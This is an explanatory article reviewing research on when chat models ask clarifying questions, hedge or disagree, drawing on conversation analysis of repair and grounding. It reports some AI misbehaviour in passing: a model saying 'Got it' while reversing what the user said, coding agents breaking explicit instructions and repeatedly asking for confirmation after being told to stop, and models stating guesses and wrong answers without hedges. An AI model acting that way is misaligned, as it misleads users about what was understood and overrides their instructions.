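# How chat model behaviour and interface design affect clarifying questions and expressed uncertainty

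## What are clarifying questions, expressed uncertainty and disagreement for in a conversation?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. People use chat models for recipes, computer code, letters to landlords and explanations of blood tests. Many of these requests leave out something that matters or rest on a mistake. When this happens in conversation between people, the listener can ask what the other person meant or wants (a clarifying question), say how likely she is to be wrong (what researchers call expressed uncertainty), or disagree. Chat models can do all three, but Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* that they rarely ask clarifying questions.

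Developers build a chat model in stages. First they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on example requests paired with good replies. Next, in preference training, people compare replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind they rate more highly. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings and then does the scoring. Finally, the company that offers the product writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Shaikh and colleagues describe the outcome as a system trained mainly to follow instructions, and argue that good dialogue takes more than that. Psychologists and sociologists had worked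 out in some detail what else it takes decades earlier, by studying recordings of people talking.

### Grounding

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, begin with a man who wants to know how much time off a colleague has. "How much does Norman get off," he says. The other man says "pardon". The first repeats himself, and the second answers: "oh, only Friday and Monday". It seems natural to say that the first man asked his question by uttering the sentence. Clark and Schaefer think this is wrong. His first attempt only presented a question, and he has not succeeded in asking it until both men have reason to believe that the second has understood. Had the reply been "about six hundred pounds a month", they point out, the first man would have learned that something had gone astray, and the pair would have needed several more turns to put it right. (A turn is one message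 by one party.)

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "grounding" for the way people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. One person presents something, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and they continue until both believe the understanding is good enough for their purpose. How much understanding is enough varies a great deal. Someone listening to gossip needs the gist, while someone taking down a telephone number needs every digit. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the number back over 70% of the time.

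A simpler theory would have people assume that they have been understood unless somebody complains. Clark and Schaefer hold that this asks too little, and that people look for positive evidence. They list five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- the listener goes on paying attention
- the listener starts on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer
- the listener nods or says "uh huh"
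- the listener shows what she has understood, for instance by paraphrasing it
- the listener repeats the words exactly

An answer moves the conversation along and shows how the listener understood the question. Because a relevant next turn counts as evidence of understanding, nobody has to add a separate confirmation, and grounding does not go on forever with every "uh huh" needing an "uh huh" of its own.

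People also try to minimise the total work that the two of them do in a conversation. The idea goes back to *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), which studied how two people settle on a description of a thing. A speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener help refine it, because polishing it alone would take more effort than a quick exchange. Under older theories, speakers were supposed to produce a sentence that the listener would understand at once. On this view, a vague request to a chat model may be a sensible way to start rather than a failing on the user's part, provided that the model helps to refine it.

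The effort each move takes depends on the medium, and Clark and Brennan compared seven, from face-to-face talk to letters. In person, a well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort. Over a keyboard link, it is slow to produce and may interrupt the other typist. Handing over the turn also takes more effort, so people try to do more within each one. A chat window has much in common with the computer terminals and early email that Clark and Brennan wrote about. The text stays on the screen and the turns do not overlap. The user has no face to watch, so the main evidence of how the model understood a request is the answer itself. The effort is also uneven in a way that the 1991 comparison did not have to consider, since a model can produce a page in seconds while the user must still read it and type any correction.

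Evidence of understanding can also mislead. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes a frustrating coding session in which the user said that some code would go back into its framework later, but that today he had to get out of a loop. The model's reply began "Got it. That's the right call today", then ruled out putting the code back later. People take this kind of acknowledgement as a sign that they have been understood, but the model had reversed half of what the user said. Bensen offers two cases, both from his own sessions, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

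### Repair

When understanding fails, people fix it, and conversation analysts call this repair. The founding paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), drew on a large collection of taped everyday talk. It uses "repair" rather than "correction" because people often rework things that contained no error, as when a speaker hunts for a name. A repair has a trouble source (the words that caused the difficulty), an initiation (somebody signals that there is a problem) and an outcome, which is usually success. Either the original speaker or someone else can start the repair, and either can complete it, which gives four combinations.

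| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A woman says "this year", then "I mean this quarter" |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here; Roger asks "He is?"; Dan replies "Well he was" |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name; the listener supplies "Dan" |
| Listener | Listener | One person says "playing around"; the other offers "fooling around" |

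Repair is common, happening roughly once every 1.4 minutes according to one study cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). Another study cited there found that people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing a machine.

Some of the four combinations are much more common than others. Speakers fix most problems in their own speech, partly because they get the first chance, during the sentence or just after it. Listeners wait until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer. When they do step in, they usually just point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even when they clearly know the answer. In one example, a man says that he likes "that waiter over there". His friend asks "Wait-er?", and the man replies "Waitress, sorry".

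Listeners can point to a problem in what they heard with weaker or stronger questions, the stronger ones being more specific. "Huh?" shows only that something went wrong. "Who?" narrows the problem to a person, repeating part of what was said identifies the word, and "You mean X?" proposes an answer that the speaker need only confirm. Schegloff and colleagues found that people prefer the stronger forms and sometimes break off a weak one halfway to replace it. A good clarifying question from a chat model would also take a stronger form.

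People rarely correct each other outright in the recordings, and when they do, they tend to soften it with an "I think", turn it into a question, or make a joke of it. According to the 1977 paper, a listener who has understood well enough to supply the correction has also understood well enough to carry on, which is what people normally do. When she stops to correct the speaker instead, he hears disagreement as well as help with a word. The paper notes an apparent exception in how parents talk to children, and perhaps in how anyone talks to a learner, though the evidence for this was little more than passing observation.

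Repairs also differ in where they come, counting from the trouble source. In second-position repair, the listener responds to a puzzling turn by asking about it. But a listener may misunderstand without noticing. Then the first sign of trouble is a reply that does not fit, and the original speaker has to point out the misunderstanding. This is third-position repair, the subject of Schegloff (1992), *Repair after Next Turn*. In one of his recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing. The press officer sees the mistake and explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. The engineer says "Oh!" and begins again with the roads, so the repair has allowed a second try at the reply.

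Sometimes the listener notices the misunderstanding instead, one step later. A colonel telephones Phil, the manager of a truck yard, and asks about requests for trucks. The person on the line is the manager's son, also called Phil, who says, "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff argues that after these two points, conversation has no regular place for discovering that the parties have understood different things. The misunderstanding will come to light only if later talk happens to depend on it. Some speakers let a misunderstanding pass even when they have the chance to correct it, and Schegloff observes that they may then appear to have endorsed it.

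Both kinds of repair can occur in one short exchange with a chat model. Suppose a user types, "How do I get rid of a mole?" The model explains how doctors remove moles from the skin. The user writes, "No, I mean the one digging up my lawn." The model then asks whether the user wants to kill the animal or move it elsewhere. The third turn is a third-position repair because the trouble lay in the user's own first message, the model's answer exposed it, and the user both started and completed the fix. The fourth turn starts a second-position repair. "Get rid of" still has two readings, so the model, as the listener, asks which one the user means before answering. The user has to complete that repair in a fifth turn. If the model had asked "On your skin or in your garden?" in the second turn, the user would not have received an irrelevant answer about skin moles.

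Research on chat models does not always keep to these definitions. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, define third-position repair much as Schegloff does, but the follow-ups in their experiment are "Are you sure?" and two more pointed versions of it. These questions challenge the model's answer rather than rework what the user said, so on Schegloff's definition they belong in second position, with the model's answer as the trouble source. The difference matters when interpreting the results, because a model might be good at responding to a clarification such as "I meant the animal" and still abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" without good reason.

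### Three sources of error

Grounding establishes shared understanding, but two people can understand each other perfectly and both be wrong. A chat model can therefore give a wrong or useless answer because it misunderstood the request or because it relied on something false, and these problems call for different responses.

A request may be unclear because it is ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has two or more distinct readings, as when a user asks about a "mole". An underspecified request leaves out details that a good answer depends on, as when someone asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning a nut allergy. The user has the missing information, so the model can ask for it. The model can also answer with a stated assumption ("I take it you mean the animal"), which makes any misreading easy to spot and correct.

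A request can be clear even when the model does not know the answer, as when a user asks what year a particular village church got its organ. A clarifying question would not help here. It helps more to say that the model does not know, or to label the answer as a guess so that the user knows how far to rely on it.

The user may also be mistaken. "Why did Einstein get the Nobel Prize for relativity?" is a clear question, and the model may well have the relevant fact, that the prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. The model should object first. A clarifying question such as "Which part of the theory interests you?" would make things worse, because a relevant reply counts as acceptance, and both parties would now appear to agree on the false premise.

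Hedges (words such as "probably" or "I think") do not help in the first case either, because a page about skin moles is still about the wrong kind of mole, however cautiously it is worded. The three cases differ in whether the user, the model or neither has the missing information. The form of the reply is a less reliable guide to which case applies, because people soften their corrections. For example, "You mean the photoelectric effect?" is an objection phrased as a question.

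Some requests are hard to sort this way. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models 2,600 mathematical word problems that have no definite answer. An invented example of the same general kind is "Tom had some marbles and gave five to his sister. How many does he have left?" If the user dropped a number while copying the problem, the request is underspecified and a question will settle it. If the worksheet never had the number, the user is wrong to think that the problem has a solution, and the model should say so. In both cases the model doesn't know how many marbles there were, but the usual kind of expressed uncertainty, such as "probably seven", would be the worst reply because it implies evidence for seven when there is none.

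The case therefore rules out one response and leaves two, and the wording doesn't determine which is right. A single reply can do both by pointing out that the starting number is missing and asking whether the user has it. The experiment's scoring rule counts an explicit, non-numerical statement that the problem has no answer as correct. This is reasonable for testing whether models detect the missing number, but a model that also asks for it gets no extra credit.

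## How often do chat models ask before answering?

In logs of ordinary use, chat models ask a clarifying question in about 2–3% of replies. This rises to about a third when researchers remove the subject from a question, leaving it unclear what the question refers to. Neither rate alone is enough to conclude that models ask too little, because many requests are clear enough to answer and people in the assistant's role do not ask very often either.

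### Conversations with models and with people

Shaikh and colleagues compared three collections of English conversations. In WildChat, people talked to OpenAI models and agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. The second collection came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, both parties were people, one playing a customer and the other an assistant who handled requests about hotels, trains and similar topics.

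The researchers listed what a turn can do, such as clarifying, following up on an answer or repairing a misunderstanding, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the turns. To check the model's labels, three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations by hand. The model scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.67 for clarification, and the hand-labelled sample had only seven examples of it, so small differences between the rates are weak evidence.

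Models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as models did; these build on the previous turn rather than clarify it. Models tended to write more instead. In 45% of their turns, they went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. A long reply can cover several interpretations of a request, so the user doesn't have to answer a question but must find the part that applies.

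Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models were a third as likely as humans to start a clarification, but the humans they counted were the users, who have a different job in the conversation. Their label also covers statements that clear up a misunderstanding, so some of the users' 6% may not have been questions. The human assistants in MultiWOZ are a fairer comparison because they do the same job as the models, and they also clarified in about 2% of their turns.

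The comparison doesn't show that models ask for clarification as often as people would, because the tasks differ. Booking a hotel in MultiWOZ involves a short list of known details, whereas a WildChat user might want anything from a cover letter to a computer program. An assistant's question such as "Which day?" may also have been labelled a follow-up rather than a clarification, and most of the researchers' early disagreements were about the line between the two. People and models do differ in how often they ask follow-up questions. MultiWOZ customers asked 1.7 times as many as the human assistants, while WildChat and Bing Chat users asked 15.6 times as many as the models. The logs are therefore better evidence that models rarely ask for more information than that they clarify less than a human assistant would.

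Shaikh and colleagues report that users reworded a request in 5% of their turns and repaired a misunderstanding in 18%, compared with 4% and 3% in MultiWOZ. WildChat users also opened 10.7% of sessions by rewording or correcting a request from the previous 30 minutes. Shaikh and colleagues call these restarts and write that they were more common than repairs, so the 5% and the 18% may have been swapped.

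Users were also more likely to signal trouble if they had done so in the previous turn. In WildChat, the probability was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 after such a turn. In Bing Chat, it went from 0.08 to 0.32. An early misunderstanding might cause later ones, but a difficult task or a demanding user would produce the same pattern.

### Recognising an ambiguous question

A model that rarely asks clarifying questions may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate the two. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that human annotators have checked for multiple readings, and 575 of them were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

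Ten models first answered the questions. In a separate run, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then sorted the answers from the first run by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie did all this with and without Wikipedia passages that a search had retrieved for the question. These are the percentages for six of the models without the passages:

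| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

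Su and Cardie interpret these results as "knowing but not showing", meaning that most models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it but almost never asked the user about it. However, the models often failed to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it said the same of 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models on this measure, averaged 62% correct across the two groups of questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms by counting a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, as a great many short questions can.

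These models detected ambiguity less reliably than the headline suggests, and they rarely asked for clarification even when they did detect it. GPT-4.1 labelled ambiguous questions as ambiguous 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones.

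The Wikipedia passages made most models ask less. With them, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 2.4% of ambiguous questions, half its rate without them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but an encyclopedia article can't show which Annie the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that models take the mere presence of relevant text as a cue that the question is answerable. If this holds for newer models, it would matter for any chat product that searches the web before replying.

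The models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026. Its newest OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. The main text names Claude 3.5 models, but one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 versions, so it is not certain which versions produced the Claude results.

### Newer models

Models ask more when the gap in a question is obvious. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they put both versions to five models whose weights anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 31.7% to 35.9%.

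That is far above the rates in Su and Cardie's study, but both the questions and the models differ. It is obvious that something is missing from a question about "this chief", whereas "Who played Annie?" reads like a complete question. The comparison therefore can't show whether newer models have become more willing to ask.

In the other two thirds of cases, the models answered without asking. Only 27 of those 471 answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, so users would seldom have learned that the model had filled it in itself. The answers were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. The error rate was not higher partly because some of the shortened questions still gave strong hints. The test setup may have discouraged clarifying questions, because the system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and the researchers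 had turned step-by-step reasoning off or down to its lowest setting.

The two raters originally marked replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers, and occasionally as right ones, so the scores did not show how often models asked. An audit before the final analysis moved 238 such replies to the shortened questions into a separate category. These replies make up all but one of the cases where a model did not answer. Sadi and colleagues had already published an earlier version with the uncorrected figures.

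The leading commercial models also tend to answer first. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on AmbigQA questions, database queries and requests for charts. A language model simulated the user, with one intended meaning for each request, and revealed the relevant detail when the tested model asked about it or got it wrong. With no hint that a request might be ambiguous, both models usually tried to answer in the first turn. They made 0.8 to 0.9 wrong assumptions per conversation on AmbigQA and about 1.2 on charts.

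These numbers make guessing look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Dutta and colleagues ran a separate conversation for every reading of every question, which gave 3,649 conversations from 1,142 AmbigQA questions. A model that always guessed the same reading of a question and never asked could be right first time in about 31% of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as that, completing 32% and 30.5% of their conversations without a wrong assumption, a repeated question or an irrelevant one. Real users presumably mean the most common reading most of the time, so a good guess would be right more often for them than it was in this test.

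When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to seek clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and final accuracy went from 63% to 60%. Sometimes the model kept dividing a point the user had already settled into ever finer options. It also asked for confirmation of things it had inferred correctly. The instruction caused far less repetition on chart requests, perhaps because a table of data leaves fewer things to ask about.

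### Asking about words and asking about the task

People often don't ask for clarification when something is ambiguous. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, described a target structure, and the other, the builder, placed the blocks. Although only the architect could see the target, clarifying questions made up just 3.1% of the utterances. Another 3.7% were requests for confirmation, such as "like that?"

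The builders asked about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be, which way a row should run, or whether the pattern would repeat on the other side. They hardly ever asked what a word referred to. When the architect's words were unclear, they often placed some blocks and then checked. In one conversation, the architect wanted a block on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed, and the architect replied that they had meant a different block. The builder moved the blocks and asked "like that?" A wrong guess in this game wastes a few seconds, and the architect can see it at once.

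At the same point in that conversation, a language model asked which block "the previous one" meant. Madge and colleagues examined a small set of phrases that could refer to more than one object or place in the game. The human builders had asked about none of them, while the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five. The models also asked some sensible questions about colour and position, but unlike the builders, they did not act first and then check.

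The counts are tiny, and the models were small or old even in 2025. The instructions also required the model playing the builder to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, and its reply had a slot for one. The experiment can therefore show what models ask about when told to ask, but not how often they would ask unprompted. It also shows that the number of ambiguities a model ignores is a poor measure of how well it converses, because people ignore many of the same ones without much harm.

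### Coding agents

Acting first and checking later is riskier when the model does a lot before anyone looks. A coding agent is a chat model with tools for reading and changing files and running commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code and found that each user message set off around ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. No user would want a question about each of those decisions, so a useful agent has to make most of its choices without raising them with the user.

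Two large studies disagree about how often Claude Code stops to ask. One of them, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports in a blog post about the study that, on the most complex tasks, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

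Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers call the difference from Anthropic's figures surprising and do not explain it.

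Part of the difference comes from comparing all turns with turns on the hardest tasks. The users also differ, since Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public code. The two teams may also have counted different things as a question. Anthropic reports that only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35%, the agent offered a choice between approaches, which also asks what the user wants. In many of the others, it needed test results, a password or permission to go ahead. Anthropic adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so even the higher rate is weak evidence that it asks well.

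One benchmark result suggests that coding agents often don't ask the right questions. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for finding the questions a coding task requires and compares it with existing agents. Claude Code had an F1 score of 9.6%, and OpenHands, another coding agent, had 10.6%. F1 falls when an agent misses needed questions or asks unneeded ones. The new method scored higher, at 19.9%, but still made one or both of these errors.

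Users make up for some of this by objecting afterwards. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Not all of these objections stem from missing questions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to classify 16,118 such episodes from 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes. In 44% of those, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent had filled it with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination (separate pages to click through) and got a page that scrolled endlessly.

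Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate that a well-chosen question might have prevented the complaint in about 12% of all episodes. The number of bad guesses could be higher, since the logs include only those that a developer noticed and mentioned. The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, where there was nothing to ask about. In some of these cases, the agent had kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it to stop.

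## Do chat models show their uncertainty, and do readers act on it?

Chat models state most of their wrong answers as plainly as their right ones, so their wording is a weak guide to how often they are wrong. Readers respond when a model hedges. In a 2026 experiment, hedging only on wrong moves led people to accept far fewer of them and only slightly fewer correct moves. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty seemed to put people off correct moves as well, because that uncertainty was almost unrelated to which moves were wrong.

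### Three kinds of confidence

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers can sometimes estimate this from the probabilities the model uses to predict text. When a company keeps those probabilities private, researchers can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Stated confidence is what the model tells the user, either in words such as "probably" or as a percentage. Perceived confidence is how sure the reader thinks the model is, based on what it says.

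Calibration is how closely the confidence placed in statements matches how often they prove true. Suppose a model says "probably" on 100 answers and 55 of them are right. If users read "probably" as 75%, they overestimate the model's accuracy on those answers by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that researchers repeat each question to estimate the model's internal confidence, and on average 60% of the repeats agree with the original answer. The internal confidence was then only 5 points too high, and the choice of word added the other 15.

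Researchers often sum this up as the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every group. Suppose the same model gives another 100 answers with no hedge, users take these as 95% certain, and 80 are right. The gap is 15 points, and averaging it with the first group's 20-point gap gives an overall error of 17.5 points, usually written 0.175.

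A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. If it is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the model expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random hedging scores 0.5, and a model that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones scores 1. The 200 answers in the example score 0.64.

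### How well hedges match accuracy

In the May 2026 test by Sadi and colleagues, which compared complete questions with versions that lacked their subject, 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but so many errors had no hedge that hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56). The models also did not clearly mark their guesses about what a question referred to. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

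The 75% figure somewhat overstates how often answers were worded plainly, because Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements. Their two raters agreed poorly at first on what to count, and reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. The instruction to answer concisely may have discouraged hedging, and preference training also tends to favour confident wording.

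To measure how well calibrated a model's wording is, researchers have to turn the words into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. A model's "stated" confidence in this study is therefore close to how confident an average reader would think it sounds. The researchers then asked a range of models hard factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, first without mentioning uncertainty and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure.

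| Model | Calibration error: default | Calibration error: told to hedge | AUROC: default | AUROC: told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

A one-sentence instruction greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's calibration but did not improve that of GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test. The calibration error excludes questions that a model declined to answer, so some of Claude's improvement may have come from declining the hardest ones. Both companies have since replaced these models.

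Users rarely add instructions of this kind, so Tao and colleagues also tried to change how a model hedges by default. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, on sentences whose hedges matched how much its repeated answers varied. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, even though the training questions came from that test.

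A model's words also don't fully reflect its internal confidence. Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence in 23 downloadable models, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and finally percentages the models stated themselves. Results were better in English than in most of the other languages.

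That order does not hold for open questions, which are closer to what people ask a chat model. In a smaller check on open questions, the average probability of the words in an answer had a calibration error of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges, and both are bad. The probability of a sentence depends partly on how predictable its phrasing is, so it measures confidence much less directly than the probability of a multiple-choice option does.

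### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

People read a hedge as a range of confidence levels. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give a lower and an upper limit for how confident a model sounded in each of 80 sentences. In English, the limits averaged 39% and 61%. Japanese speakers rated the most confident sentences lower than speakers of most other languages did. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

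This would matter less if each model used its hedges consistently, because a regular user could learn how much confidence that model's "perhaps" indicates. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, estimated the internal confidence behind each sentence from repeated answers, and calculated the average confidence for each hedge. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge again.

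For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on questions of other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but perhaps partly because all its hedges went with similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to rank their expressions in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it chose "possibly" or "likely".

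A limited vocabulary is probably not the main obstacle to the strongest models expressing uncertainty well. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated forecasts of an event, such as a flood, and had them choose words from a fixed list to describe how likely it was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and its choices differed from expert usage by only 8 percentage points on average. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, did badly. If GPT-5.4 hedges poorly in its own answers, it is more likely because it misjudges its chance of being right or leaves its doubt out.

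The models also had to describe how certain each forecast was. This is separate from the probability itself, since a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%. On this task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model passed 0.40. These scores make the models look worse than they should, because the scoring favoured models that used all seven descriptions, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", even though the most spread-out forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the spread of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

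### Training a model to hedge faithfully

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed that the wording of an answer should reflect the model's internal confidence, and called this faithfulness. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method that needs a list of questions but no correct answers, because it estimates confidence from the model's own answers.

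1. The researchers put a question to the model ten times and keep all ten answers.
2. They split each answer into separate claims. They could skip this step in their experiments because nearly all the answers were short and made only one claim.
3. For each claim, they work out what share of the other nine answers do not contradict it.
4. They look up that share in a table based on studies of how people use probability words. A share between 55% and 70% becomes "likely", for example, and anything above 90% becomes "certain".
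5. A second model works the hedge into the sentence, and the hedged claims together make a new answer.

The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the new answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times who directed a film, and it names Lee seven times, Park twice and Cruz once. Each answer naming Lee agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so it is rewritten as "It is likely that Lee directed the film." Each answer naming Park agrees with one of the other nine, or 11%, so its hedge is "almost impossible". The answer naming Cruz agrees with none, so its hedge is "impossible". All ten rewritten answers go into the training data, so the model should still name Lee about seven times in ten while learning the right hedge for each name.

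Keeping the unlikely answers can lead a model to reply with only an answer it rates as unlikely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't answer the question, and most users would surely prefer "I don't know".

Eikema and colleagues scored faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between how decisive an answer sounds and how confident the model is. They averaged over bands of confidence, so a model whose wording had no connection to its confidence would score about 0.5. Before training, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the score to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the training raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. A simpler version, which only added a sentence such as "It is likely" at the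 end, did less well. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the version and the questions.

Training a model to be faithful makes its stated confidence match its internal confidence, but it can't correct the internal confidence. If a model repeats the same misconception ten times out of ten, it learns to state that misconception with certainty.

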